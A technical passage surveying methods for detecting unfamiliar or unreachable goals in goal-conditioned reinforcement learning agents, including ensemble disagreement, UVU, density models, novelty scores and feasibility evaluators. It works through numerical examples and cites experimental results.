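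A much cruder score can also work in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 members worked equally well in two of their mazes, and concluded that extremely accurate estimates of uncertainty were unnecessary. Their method chose among many candidate goals, so picking a slightly worse one did little harm. Inaccurate estimates do more harm in a detector that has to reject particular goals, as the coloured-door experiment below shows.

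### One network instead of many

Running N value functions multiplies the computation, which Diaz-Bone and colleagues say limits the use of their method with large networks such as language models. Universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), a method from Zanger and colleagues, trains only one network. It resembles random network distillation, which trains one network to copy a fixed random one and scores an input by the copy's error. In UVU, the trained network must instead solve a value-learning problem whose correct answer is known in advance.

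Zanger and colleagues write z for the goal and g for a random network whose weights never change. From g they construct a synthetic reward for each recorded step:

r_g = g(s,a,z) − γg(s′,a′,z)

Moving the last term to the other side gives g(s,a,z) = r_g + γg(s′,a′,z). This is the equation a value function must satisfy, so g is the value function for the reward r_g. Adding up the discounted rewards along a path gives the same result, because each reward subtracts the term that the next one adds back, leaving only the first term, g(s,a,z).

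A second network, u, then learns values for this reward by ordinary temporal-difference training. It trains on the rewards and never directly on the outputs of g. The uncertainty score is

(u(s,a,z) − g(s,a,z))²

If the recordings cover the path the policy would take, the rewards determine the values completely and u ends up equal to g. If the path leaves the recordings, many different functions fit the rewards equally well, and u settles on one that depends on its random start. Subtracting the equation for g from the equation for u shows how the error travels. On each recorded step, once training has finished,

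u(s,a,z) − g(s,a,z) = γ[u(s′,a′,z) − g(s′,a′,z)]

A gap at one step therefore reappears at the step before it, multiplied by γ.

### A worked chain

Zanger and colleagues illustrate this with a row of states in which the recordings contain only action a. The policy under test takes a in states s₁ and s₂ but switches to the untried action b in s₃. They use γ = 0.7 and replace the networks with tables of random numbers. The numbers below are invented, but any others with a gap of 1 at the untried action would give the same gaps.

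| State and action | Fixed value g | Learned value u | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₃, b (untried) | −0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| s₂, a | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| s₁, a | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

No recording contains action b in s₃, so u keeps its random starting value of 0.60 there. The step from s₂ to s₃ has the reward 0.50 − 0.7 × (−0.40) = 0.78, and the learned value at s₂ becomes 0.78 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 1.20. One step earlier, the reward is 0.20 − 0.7 × 0.50 = −0.15, and the learned value becomes −0.15 + 0.7 × 1.20 = 0.69. u and g differ even though both satisfy every equation the recordings provide.

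A myopic score would be close to zero at s₁, because the recordings contain that exact state and action. The UVU score there is 0.24, two steps before the policy does anything unfamiliar. If the policy had kept taking action a to the end of the row, u would have matched g everywhere and the score would have been zero.

The discount factor γ controls how far ahead of an untried action the disagreement can be detected. Ten steps before the action, a gap of 1 has shrunk to 0.03 with γ = 0.7 and to 0.35 with γ = 0.9. A single threshold is therefore more likely to catch a problem near the start of a route than the same problem near the end.

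The pattern can reverse when the policy behaves randomly. Zanger and colleagues also tested policies that choose b with a fixed probability in every state. For these policies, an ensemble of 128 value functions and a UVU network with 128 outputs both gave the highest uncertainty early in the row, where the agent still had many chances to pick b.

### Why the error matches an ensemble's variance

Zanger and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the UVU score and the variance of an ensemble are the same quantity:

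average of ½(u − g)² = variance of Q across random starts

The proof relies on the theory of infinitely wide neural networks, in which training acts on a network's predictions as a fixed linear operation. A trained value function then has the form

trained Q = A(initial Q) + b

where A depends on the network's design and the recorded steps, and b also depends on the rewards. Different members start from different initial values but share the same A and b, so all their disagreement comes from the term with A. The same A turns the initial difference between u and g into the final one. The factor of one half is there because u and g start as two independent random functions, and their difference has twice the variance of either.

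The rewards shift the members' average but not their spread, so a synthetic reward can stand in for the real one. For the same reason, in this theory, the spread for a given policy does not depend on whether the recordings show success or failure. A goal that the agent has thoroughly explored but never reached gets a low score, like the hopeless goals in the practice experiments.

A UVU network can have many outputs that share all the hidden layers, with each output copying its own random target. Zanger and colleagues prove that the average score over M outputs has the same distribution as the variance measured from M + 1 separate value functions. By this result, the typical error in a variance measured from 3 value functions is as large as the variance itself. The error falls to 38 percent of the variance with 15 value functions, 24 percent with 35, and 6 percent with the 512 UVU outputs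 that Zanger and colleagues used.

Besides infinite width, the proof assumes that training uses the whole dataset at every update, takes infinitely small steps, and keeps the dataset and the policy fixed. It also requires a stability condition, which temporal-difference training on fixed recordings can violate in practice and diverge.

The experiments depart from several of these conditions by training on small random batches, using a slowly updated copy of the network for the targets, and letting the policy change as the values improve. When Zanger and colleagues varied network width, UVU's performance changed in much the same way as that of the ensembles, so finite width did not put it at a special disadvantage. However, the theorem compares UVU with an ensemble, not with the true values, so UVU should also give a low score wherever an ensemble's members would agree on a wrong value.

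### Rejecting doors

To test the scores, Zanger and colleagues used GoToDoor, a grid with one door on each of its four walls. The doors differ in colour, and their colours and positions change between episodes. The goal names one of six colours, each with its own input slot. Opening the correct door earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a random spot, and the episode continues for 50 steps. An agent's return is therefore the number of times it opens the correct door.

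The agent that made the recordings followed a policy it was learning in the ordinary way when the target door was on the south or west wall. When the door was on the north or east wall, a fixed random network chose its actions. The recordings therefore include most combinations of grid and command, but they show poor behaviour for half the walls. A new agent trained on them learns to aim for north and east doors, which takes it into situations the recordings hardly cover.

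At the start of each episode, the new agent must reject four of the six colours, and it receives one of the remaining two as its goal. The baseline rejects colours at random. Every other method rejects the colours with the highest uncertainty, scored for the starting state and the action the agent would take first. There are only four doors, so two of the six colours always have no matching door. With an ideal score, the agent would reject those two colours and the colour of any door on the north or east wall that it could not open.

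The table gives average returns by maximum grid size. The ensembles have randomized priors.

| Grid size | Random rejection | Ensemble of 3 | Ensemble of 15 | Ensemble of 35 | Distillation | Distillation with prior | UVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.50 | 8.69 | 10.50 | 10.58 | 3.94 | 10.41 | 10.54 |
| 6 | 4.93 | 7.66 | 9.39 | 9.57 | 1.99 | 9.28 | 9.54 |
| 7 | 4.58 | 6.61 | 8.49 | 8.75 | 2.66 | 8.12 | 8.73 |
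| 8 | 4.06 | 5.91 | 7.68 | 7.92 | 2.53 | 7.40 | 8.03 |
| 9 | 3.66 | 5.04 | 6.69 | 7.03 | 2.39 | 6.39 | 7.29 |
| 10 | 3.39 | 4.64 | 6.09 | 6.53 | 2.25 | 5.64 | 6.72 |

When the ensemble was large, rejecting goals by disagreement gave nearly twice the return of rejecting them at random. A familiarity check on the colours alone would not have helped, since the agent had seen all six as goals.

Ensemble size mattered much more here than for choosing practice goals. Three members gave 63 percent of the improvement that 35 members gave on the smallest grid, but only 40 percent on the largest. Going from 15 to 35 members added little on small grids and 0.44 on the largest, where the routes are longest.

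UVU matched the ensemble of 35 with a single network. Its lead was large enough on grids of size 8 and 9 that the 90 percent confidence intervals did not overlap, but they overlapped on the other four sizes. Zanger and colleagues tuned every method on the largest grid and reported each method's best policy from training, so the returns somewhat overstate the performance of all the methods.

Plain random network distillation did worse than random rejection at every size. An uninformative score would have matched the random baseline, so this one must have tended to reject colours that the agent could handle. Zanger and colleagues attribute the method's weakness to computing novelty during training only for steps in the recordings, which leaves out the missing actions that should be scored as novel. This explains why the score is unreliable, but does not fully explain why it is worse than random.

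The version with a prior fixes most of this by adding the novelty of the current state and action directly to the estimate of future novelty. An action missing from the recordings then raises the score even though training never visited it. This raised the return from 2.25 to 5.64 on the largest grid, placing distillation's return between those of the ensembles of 3 and 15.

These results are good evidence that disagreement can pick out commands the agent will handle badly even when the goal is familiar. They are much weaker evidence that it can detect goals the agent has never seen, because no colour was new. The nearest thing to an unfamiliar goal was a command for a door missing from the grid. Zanger and colleagues commanded only achievable goals while collecting the data, so the pairing of that colour with that grid was probably new. They do not report each method's rejection rate for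 these commands separately from its rate for commands for north and east doors.

The inputs were also simple. The state was a list of 35 numbers giving the position and colour of each door, so there was no image or sentence encoder that could give two different goals similar representations. The return does not show what the agent did when it failed, because an agent that walked to the wrong door would score the same as one that stood still.

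The rejection rule makes the problem easier than the one a deployed agent faces. The agent always rejected exactly four colours, so the scores only had to rank six commands from the same starting position. A user normally gives one command at a time, so a deployed agent has to decide whether a single score is too high, with no other commands to compare it with. The results include no miss rate or false alarm rate for any threshold.

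## Density models and novelty scores

Ensemble disagreement needs several trained value functions, or one network built to imitate them. Comparing the purple-door command with the goals in the training data is a more direct way to catch it. The comparison needs only a record of those goals, so a designer can add it to any goal-conditioned agent, including one that learned by copying demonstrations and has no value function. A density model learns from the training goals to assign each goal a probability density. A novelty score increases with a goal's distance from the training goals, but it is not a probability.

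Density models and novelty scores lead to the same flagging rule. The designer holds back some of the training goals, fits the model to the rest, scores the held-back goals and sets a threshold that few of them cross. If 50 of 1,000 held-back goals have a density below 0.2, flagging every goal below 0.2 will flag about 5 percent of familiar goals. The designer can't tell what share of unfamiliar goals the rule will miss, because there is no sample of the unfamiliar goals that users will send.

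### Fitting a density to the goals

The simplest density model is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell-shaped bump on every training goal and averages the bumps:

p(g) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(g; gᵢ, h²)

Here g₁ to gₙ are the training goals, and N is a normal distribution centred on gᵢ with width h, called the bandwidth. A goal has a high density when many training goals are near it. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, fitted such a model to 10,000 goals that their agents had already reached, with a bandwidth of 0.1 after rescaling the coordinates. The agents crossed mazes and stacked blocks, and each goal was a list of at most six numbers.

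Kernel estimates need far more data as the number of coordinates grows. Dividing each of six coordinates into ten intervals gives a million cells, and 10,000 goals can occupy at most 1 percent of them. The problem is worse when the model covers both state and goal, as it must to detect an unfamiliar pairing of a state with a familiar goal. For images and embeddings, designers usually use neural networks instead.

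A normalizing flow is a network f that reshapes the training data, reversibly, into a simple distribution p₀, such as a normal one. A goal's density depends on where f sends it and on how much f stretches the space around it:

log p(g) = log p₀(f(g)) + log |det ∂f/∂g|

The last term is the logarithm of the stretching factor. In one dimension, this factor is the slope of f.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder that turns z back into an image. Training also pushes the values of z towards a standard normal distribution. A VAE does not give a density directly, so designers estimate it by sampling. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, drew ten values of z from the encoder q for each image and averaged

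p(z) p(x|z) / q(z|x)

where p(z) is the standard normal density and p(x|z) is the density that the decoder assigns to the image.

### Distances to the training goals

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a goal to the closest training goal, usually measured between embeddings. It needs no fitting, but the detector has to store the training goals and search them.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a goal's embedding z is from the average training embedding μ, in units of the training data's own spread:

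√[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The matrix Σ holds the variances and correlations of the embeddings. If the training embeddings vary with a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a step of 0.5 along the first axis adds little to the score, but the same step along the second is five standard deviations and adds much more.

Deep SVDD (support vector data description), which Lukas Ruff and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a network φ to map each training example g close to a fixed centre c by minimizing the average of ‖φ(g) − c‖². A new goal's novelty score is the distance between its mapped point and c. The network could reduce the training average to zero by mapping every input to c, so Ruff and colleagues removed the constant (bias) terms, which make this easier.

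The table shows four scores for the door agent, with red, green and blue equally common in training. In one encoding, purple is a mixture of red and blue, and in the other it has its own input slot. The scores use the raw encoding, without a learned network, so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. The kernel densities are relative to the density of red.

| Score | Red | Purple as a mixture | Purple in its own slot |
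|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training goal | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Distance to the centre | 0.82 | 0.41 | 1.15 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.41 | 0.71 | Unbounded |
| Kernel density, bandwidth 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Kernel density, bandwidth 0.1 | 1 | 0.00000000003 | Almost 0 |

When purple is encoded as a mixture, it lies closer to the centre than any training colour, so a detector that measures distance to the centre would accept purple more readily than red. The nearest-neighbour distance flags it as unfamiliar. The kernel estimate would flag it at the narrow bandwidth and probably accept it at the wide one. When purple has its own slot, every score flags it, and the Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit because that slot never varied in training. Changing the encoding or the bandwidth can reverse the detector's decision, although neither change affects how well the agent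 finds a purple door.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation trains a network u to match a fixed random network f on the training goals. The loss, as Zanger and colleagues write it, is

½(u(g) − f(g))²

and the same expression, evaluated on a new goal, is the novelty score. Suppose f outputs 0.80 for the red command and −0.40 for the purple one. After training, u might output 0.79 for red, which gives a score of 0.00005. Nothing in training has corrected its output for purple, so it might output 0.30, for a score of 0.245.

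The target f(g) is fixed for a given goal, so randomness in the environment does not raise the score, and the method adds only one trained network. An unfamiliar goal can still get a low score by accident. For example, if u has seen red and blue goals, and purple lies halfway between them, u may estimate f quite well for purple.

Distillation has done badly in two tests with short numerical inputs. In the coloured-door experiment of Zanger and colleagues, rejecting goals by a distillation score was worse than rejecting them at random. Pitis and colleagues compared three models for choosing practice goals in a maze where each goal was a pair of coordinates. Agents using the kernel estimate and the flow did about equally well, while the agent using distillation made very slow progress. Pitis and colleagues expected distillation to do better in many dimensions, where kernel estimates struggle,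 but did not test this.

### Choosing rare goals to practise

Researchers first used densities over goals to choose practice goals, a purpose for which rarity is an attraction. In Skew-Fit, a robot learns without being told what to do. It proposes image goals to itself, tries to reach them and stores the images it sees. A VAE then estimates the density p of each stored image, and the program resamples the images with weights

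p^α, with α between −1 and 0

before refitting the VAE to them. If the robot sees a closed door nine times as often as an open one, setting α = −1 gives each open-door image nine times the weight, which evens out the two. With α = −0.5 the weight is three times as large, and with α = 0 the method has no effect.

Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this loop spreads the goals evenly over every state the robot can reach. The density model need not be accurate. If the reweighting is mild enough, the goals become more varied as long as the model's log densities are positively correlated with the true ones. On a real robot arm, the method learned to open a door from camera images and reached a near-perfect success rate after five and a half hours. Without the reweighting, the robot only began to open the door after five hours.

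A detector needs more accurate density estimates, because it compares one goal's density with a fixed threshold. Pong and colleagues found that density estimates from the VAE kept changing and were inaccurate early in training, so they trained it without reweighting for at least the first 5,000 steps. A threshold set during that period would have been of little use later.

Pitis and colleagues choose goals more aggressively. Their method, MEGA, samples 100 candidates from the goals the agent has already reached and picks the one with the lowest density. The aim is to raise the entropy H of the reached goals, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If the agent reaches the goal g it aims at, a little more practice on g changes the entropy at the rate

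−log p(g) − H

Suppose the agent has spent 90 percent of its time in the hall, 9 percent in the kitchen and 1 percent in the attic. The entropy is 0.36, and the rates are −0.25 for the hall, 2.05 for the kitchen and 4.25 for the attic. Another visit to the hall makes the coverage less even, while a visit to the attic does the most to make it more even.

MEGA solved the coordinate maze almost 100 times faster than the best earlier method, which needed about 7.5 million steps. Some of that gain came from a more efficient learning algorithm. But agents that used the same algorithm and chose their goals in other ways did not solve the maze within a million steps, so choosing rare goals mattered too.

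### Keeping proposed subgoals plausible

Some agents break a distant goal into subgoals, and a planner that searches for subgoals can propose impossible ones. In *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem with LEAP, a planner that searches for a sequence of images where a goal-conditioned policy can get from each image to the next. Three subgoals of 64 by 64 pixels involve more than 10,000 numbers, and nearly all combinations of those numbers don't look like a real scene. When the planner searched over pixels directly, it settled on invalid images.

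LEAP searches over the VAE's short lists z instead, and minimizes

‖V‖ − λ Σₖ log p(zₖ)

V lists how far the policy would end up from each subgoal if it started from the previous one, so a perfect plan has V = 0. The second term penalizes subgoals that have low density under p, the standard normal density, and λ sets the term's weight. For a single subgoal, −log p(z) equals ½|z|² plus a constant, so the penalty for a subgoal at z = (3, 4) is 12.5λ higher than for one at the origin.

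The density term also keeps the search from exploiting errors in the value function. Nasiriany and colleagues point out that the value function gives reasonable estimates only for goals that resemble the states it trained on. Without a penalty on implausible images, the search could choose images that seem easy to reach only because their value estimates are wrong. A user's goal raises the same issue in a milder form, since the value estimate for a goal unlike any in training may be too high or too low.

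RECON, a navigation robot from 2021, samples goals from a learned distribution. It heads for a sampled goal if the goal is feasible and otherwise explores the edge of the area it knows.

### A robot that steers towards familiar places

*SCALE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a novelty score on a wheeled robot outdoors. The robot is goal-conditioned, since it navigates by camera to a place shown in a picture, but the score applies to its surroundings, not to the goal picture. The robot can get lost when its position drifts, when parked cars have moved, or when it starts somewhere unknown.

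The robot carries a map made of images from its training recordings. At each step, a value function estimates how many steps away each map image is. If every value is below −10, the robot counts as lost and a recovery procedure starts:

1. A generative model imagines several sequences of future views, in the form of embeddings.
2. A cost function scores each sequence. Its main term is the distillation error of the last imagined view, so views that resemble the training recordings cost less. Other terms penalize steps that the value function rates as hard to make, and sequences that turn the robot too little.
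3. The robot takes the first step of the cheapest sequence, looks again, and repeats the procedure until it can place itself on the map.

Chen and colleagues call this anti-novelty, because most earlier uses of distillation sent agents towards novel places. They ran 90 trials per method in a garden, an office park and a plaza, over distances of up to 200 metres.

| Method | Success rate | Average distance before a person intervened |
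|---|---|---|
| ViNG (earlier method) | 0.59 | 82.7 m |
| ReViND (earlier method) | 0.61 | 73.1 m |
| SCALE without recovery | 0.70 | 102.4 m |
| SCALE with recovery | 0.86 | 160.3 m |

The recovery procedure helped most on routes of 150 to 200 metres, where it raised successes from 17 to 24 out of 30.

Much of this improvement came from imagining future views rather than from the distillation-based novelty score. In a separate comparison, the average success rate across the three sites was 0.70 without imagined views, 0.82 with imagined views but no novelty score, and 0.88 with both. The score therefore added about 6 percentage points, a modest gain. The evidence for it is a little uncertain because the full system's success rates differ between the two sets of results in the garden (0.83 and 0.89) and the office park (0.90 and 0.92).

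The experiment also uses the value function, not the novelty score, to determine whether the robot is lost. The score then helps to choose a way back. A detector for unfamiliar commands would have to use the score in the earlier step, which this experiment did not test.

### The same goal in two coordinate systems

Pitis and colleagues warn that the entropy their method maximizes depends on how the designer represents the goal. The density also depends on this representation, which can cause serious problems for a detector.

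Suppose a robot arm trains on goals spread evenly over a round table of radius 1, and the designer records each goal as its distance x from the centre. More of the table's area lies near the rim than near the centre, so the density of x is 2x. A goal at x = 0.1 has density 0.2, and a goal at x = 0.9 has density 1.8. If the detector flags goals with density below 0.5, it flags every goal less than 0.25 from the centre.

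Another designer records the same goals as y = x². To convert a density, divide it by the slope of the new coordinate, which is 2x:

2x / 2x = 1

Every goal now has density 1, so the detector flags nothing at the same threshold. If the designer chose w = x⁴ instead, dividing the original density by 4x³ would give 1/(2x²), which is 50 at x = 0.1 and 0.62 at x = 0.9. Goals near the centre, which had the lowest density in the first system, would then have the highest.

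| Goal | Density in x | Density in y = x² | Density in w = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The training goals, the arm and its skill are the same in all three columns, and all three densities are exact. Any difference in the flag therefore comes from the encoding, not the goal. A person can see that area is the sensible measure for a round table and that the middle is well covered, but nobody knows which coordinates are sensible for a 500-number embedding of a sentence.

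In 2021, Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh made the general version of this argument. A normalizing flow finds a reversible re-encoding that turns the data into a simple distribution. The function y = x² is one such flow, and it makes the distribution of table goals uniform. Almost any continuous distribution has a re-encoding that makes every training goal equally likely, and other re-encodings can rank the goals in almost any order. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee that unusual inputs get low densities. More data or a better network would therefore not solve the problem.

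The distance scores also depend on the encoding. Rescaling or rotating the coordinates does not change the Mahalanobis distance, but a nonlinear transformation, such as replacing x with x², does.

Densities may still work in practice because designers tend to choose meaningful coordinates, such as positions on a table, and unusual goals may have low densities in those coordinates. Pitis and colleagues suspect that their method succeeded largely because their coordinates were directly relevant to the tasks. A learned goal embedding may not have this property, so each encoder has to be checked.

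### Foreign images with high densities

This argument helps explain a failure of real density models. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of image model, including flows and VAEs, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the animals and vehicles. A detector that flags low densities would have accepted the house numbers. For one class of flow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the pixel values of the house numbers, which have a similar average to those of the training photographs but vary less.

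A toy model shows how inputs that vary less can have higher density. Each training input consists of 100 independent numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The log density of an input z is −½|z|² plus a constant, so it is highest when every number is zero. The first term is about −50 for a typical training input, since |z|² is about 100. It is about −12.5 for unfamiliar inputs whose numbers have half the standard deviation, so nearly all of them score higher than nearly all the training data. By the same reasoning, an agent trained on pictures of cluttered rooms might rate a photograph of a blank wall as a very familiar goal.

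Image densities may also contain little information about the part of the picture that defines the goal. Pong and colleagues trained one VAE on a balanced set of door images and another on a set in which the door was nearly always closed. On test images spread evenly over all the door's positions, the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for a better fit, was 20,175.4 for the first VAE and 20,178.0 for the second. Rarely seeing an open door raised the second VAE's score by only 2.6, a difference that changes in lighting or background could easily hide.

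### Three attempts at a repair

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a typicality test in 2019. It flags inputs with unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones, by checking whether

|−log p(g) − H| > ε

for some tolerance ε. The expression between the bars is the one that MEGA uses to choose practice goals, with the sign removed. In the toy model, the training scores have a standard deviation of about 7, so a foreign input at −12.5 is more than five standard deviations from the average of −50, and the test flags it.

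The test is weaker on subtler shifts. If the foreign numbers have a standard deviation of 0.9, the average score is −40.5, only 1.3 standard deviations from the training average of −50. Averaging the scores of 25 such inputs would reveal the difference, which is why the original test works on batches, but users usually send one command at a time. Some strange inputs pass at any tolerance. An input with one number equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to zero scores exactly −50, although a value of 10 is essentially impossible in the training data.

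A likelihood ratio divides an input's density under one model by its density under a second. In 2019, Jie Ren and colleagues trained the second model on corrupted copies of the training data, so that it learned the background but not the finer content. If an input has a high density only because of its background, its density is high under both models, so the ratio is not high.

Dividing by the reference density also removes the coordinate problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. If the reference model spreads goals evenly over x, the ratio at x = 0.1 is 0.2/1 = 0.2. In the coordinate y, the training density is 1 and the reference density is 5, so the ratio is still 0.2. But a reference that spreads goals evenly over the table's area gives the same goal a ratio of 1 in either coordinate. The designer now has to choose a reference instead of coordinates,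 and that choice determines which goals the detector flags.

The third approach is to fit the density to learned features instead of pixels. In 2020, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and these relationships are much the same in photographs of any subject. Flows fitted to the internal features of an object-recognition network were far better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. An agent's goal embedding is also a feature vector, so applying this approach to goals takes little extra work. However, errors in the encoder carry over to the density model. If the encoder maps "the door that isn't red" almost to "the red door", no density model over embeddings can separate the two.

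In 2025, however, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that detectors built on a classifier's features test for something other than unfamiliarity. A network trained to tell cats from dogs keeps the features that separate them, and an aeroplane may have some of those features and so be scored as familiar. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem, and that generative models had limits of their own. A goal encoder may have a similar problem, because it is trained to separate the goals it is given, not to keep the information that would distinguish a new one.

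Researchers tested these repairs on images, and Ren and colleagues also used DNA sequences. None of the experiments involved giving an agent a goal, so it is unknown how much the repairs would help with commands, if at all.

### Rare goals and goals out of reach

Even a density that passed all these tests would measure only how common a goal is. Some of the systems above also use a value function to judge what the agent can reach. LEAP adds its density term to a value estimate, and SCALE uses a value threshold to decide when the robot is lost.

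MEGA shows what happens when that second judgement is weak. Its candidate goals are all states the agent has reached at least once. Pitis and colleagues still guard against goals the agent could not reach again by discarding any candidate whose value is below a cutoff. The cutoff starts at −3. It drops by 1 when the agent has reached more than 70 percent of its last ten goals, which allows harder goals, and rises by 1 when the agent has reached fewer than 30 percent. The cutoff made little difference in most of their experiments, but it helped considerably when they added the task's own distant goals to the candidates.

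The cutoff was not enough in the block-stacking task. The table has no walls, and the arm sometimes knocked a block onto the floor. The record of achieved goals then included the block's position on the floor, and MEGA chose that goal for practice because it was rare. After about 5 million steps, performance began to worsen as the agent pursued difficult goals off the table. Pitis and colleagues add that an agent that sets its own goals this way might start to choose unsafe ones.

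A detector that flags rare goals would at first reject a command to put the block on the floor. But each time the block lands there by accident, it adds another floor position to the record and raises the density there. After enough accidents, the detector would accept the command, even if the agent had become no better at deliberately placing the block on the floor.

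## Estimating whether a goal can be reached

A detector can estimate whether the agent would reach a goal, instead of measuring how common the goal is. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, which they call an evaluator, for agents that propose their own targets while planning. It takes the current state and a target as inputs, so a designer could also give it a user's goal.

### Arrival within a number of steps

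Let D be the number of steps an agent takes to reach goal g for the first time, starting in state s and following its policy π. If the agent never arrives, D is infinite. The goal's τ-feasibility is the probability that the agent arrives within τ steps:

p(D ≤ τ) = p(D = 1) + p(D = 2) + … + p(D = τ)

A goal is τ-feasible if this probability is above zero.

Suppose the door agent is on a slippery floor, three squares from a red door, with a pit nearby that ends the episode. It reaches the door in three steps half the time, in four steps 30 percent of the time and in five steps 10 percent of the time, and otherwise falls into the pit. The τ-feasibility is 0 for two steps, 0.5 for three, 0.8 for four and 0.9 for five or more.

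D depends on the policy. If the goal is a purple door five steps away but the agent walks to a red one instead, D is infinite for this agent, even though another policy could reach the purple door. An exact τ-feasibility would therefore measure the agent's competence directly. It still would not detect a command that the goal encoder encodes incorrectly, because the evaluator receives the same embedding as the policy.

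### Reachable, impossible and closed-off targets

Zhao and colleagues call a target reachable if some policy can get there from the current state. An impossible target, such as a grid with no agent on it, is not a state of the world. Some are harder to spot because they contain all the right pieces, such as a picture of the agent surrounded by lava. A closed-off target is a real state that no policy can reach from the current one.

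The agent cannot drop the sword or the shield, so the items it holds determine which kinds of state remain open.

| Agent now holds | Target: neither | Target: sword only | Target: shield only | Target: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Sword only | Closed | Open | Closed | Open |
| Shield only | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Both | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |

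In seven of the 16 combinations of starting state and target, the target can't be reached, and three of the four kinds of target can be reached from some starting states but not others. Without a correct estimate of which targets can be reached, an agent that already holds both items may plan a route to the monster through a state where it holds neither.

Many goals describe a set of states, such as "go to any red door". Zhao and colleagues prove that removing the unreachable states from such a set does not change its feasibility. A set is therefore unreachable only if every state in it is unreachable.

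### Adding one step until arrival

The evaluator learns D from recorded steps. If the agent went from state s to state s′, the update is

D(s,g) ← 1 + D(s′,g)

with two exceptions. If s′ satisfies the goal, D(s′,g) is 0. If s′ ends the episode without satisfying the goal, as when the agent steps into lava, D(s′,g) is infinite.

Suppose the agent walks from square A to square B and then to a red door, and the network initially estimates that the door is 7 steps from each square. The step from B to the door changes B's estimate to 1, and the step from A to B then changes A's estimate to 2. If the goal is instead a door that does not exist, and the agent walks back and forth between A and B, both estimates rise from 7 to 8, then to 9, and so on. They keep rising because the agent never reaches a goal where the distance is zero. Repeated updates push the estimate for any unreachable goal towards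 infinity in the same way.

The rule doesn't require labels for impossible goals, only a test of whether a state satisfies a goal. The evaluator also learns from steps the agent took while pursuing a different goal, so it can train alongside an existing agent without changing the agent.

A network cannot output infinity, so the evaluator outputs a histogram with T bars. Bars 1 to T − 1 give the probability of arriving in exactly that many steps, and the last bar gives the probability of taking longer or never arriving. Each update shifts the histogram for the next state s′ one bar to the right and moves the histogram for the current state s towards the result. For an unreachable goal, all the probability should end up in the last bar. The first τ bars sum to the τ-feasibility for any τ below T, so one network covers many time limits.

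Zhao and colleagues used 16 bars, but opposite corners of a 12-by-12 grid are 22 moves apart, so their evaluator would give the same output for a far corner as for an impossible target. This matters little for a planner that breaks its route into short stages. A detector for users' commands would need more bars to avoid refusing distant goals.

### Impossible goals in the training data

The update pushes an estimate towards infinity only if unreachable goals appear in training, and ordinary relabelling supplies few or none. The usual form takes each goal from a later point in the same recording, so the agent reached every one. An evaluator trained this way can only extrapolate from these successes when it is given an impossible target. A variant that also takes goals from earlier in the recording produces some that can no longer be reached, such as a state from before the agent picked up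 the sword. Both forms take every goal from a real recording, so neither can produce a target that is not a state of the world. Short recordings worsen the problem because they contain few distant goals.

Zhao and colleagues add two sources of training targets:

- **Targets from the generator.** For some recorded steps, the program replaces the goal with a target from the same generative model that proposes targets during planning. Some of these are impossible. No recorded step ever satisfies them, so their estimates rise.
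- **Targets from other episodes.** The program pairs a step with a state from another episode on the same grid. In one episode the agent might pick up the sword first, and in another the shield. Pairing a sword-only state from one with a shield-only target from the other gives the evaluator a closed-off goal.

The generator also proposes some unreachable targets. States from other episodes can never provide the evaluator with such targets, but they do provide distant reachable goals that a short recording leaves out.

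In the standard mixture, half the training targets come from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator. Adding distant or impossible targets leaves less training time for the nearby ones that matter most for planning.

### Tests on planning agents

Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to three existing agents. Skipper generates candidate states, joins them into a graph and heads for the next state on the best route. LEAP, the planner from Nasiriany and colleagues, searches for a chain of subgoals. Dyna imagines single steps and uses them as extra training data for its value function. The tests also used a second grid in which the agent always has both items, so no states are closed off and impossible targets are the main problem.

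In the main test, Skipper trained for 1.5 million steps on 50 sword-and-shield grids of 12 by 12 squares, and the training was repeated with 20 random seeds. Each trained agent then faced 80 new grids, 20 at each of four lava densities. Two densities were lower than in training and two were higher, and the average of all four equalled the training density. The agent always started without the sword or shield, at the edge farthest from the monster.

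About 3 percent of the generator's targets were impossible and about 5 percent were closed off. If a planner picked three subgoals at random and 8 percent of targets were bad, about 22 percent of its plans would contain at least one bad subgoal. The share can be higher in practice because planners look for short routes, and an impossible state that seems close can look like a shortcut.

Skipper already estimated which states it could reach. Adding the evaluator reduced the errors in these estimates for impossible and closed-off targets, and also for distant reachable ones. The agent chose both kinds of unreachable target less often and performed better on the new grids. Zhao and colleagues report these changes as curves with 95 percent confidence intervals and call them significant, but do not summarize their size.

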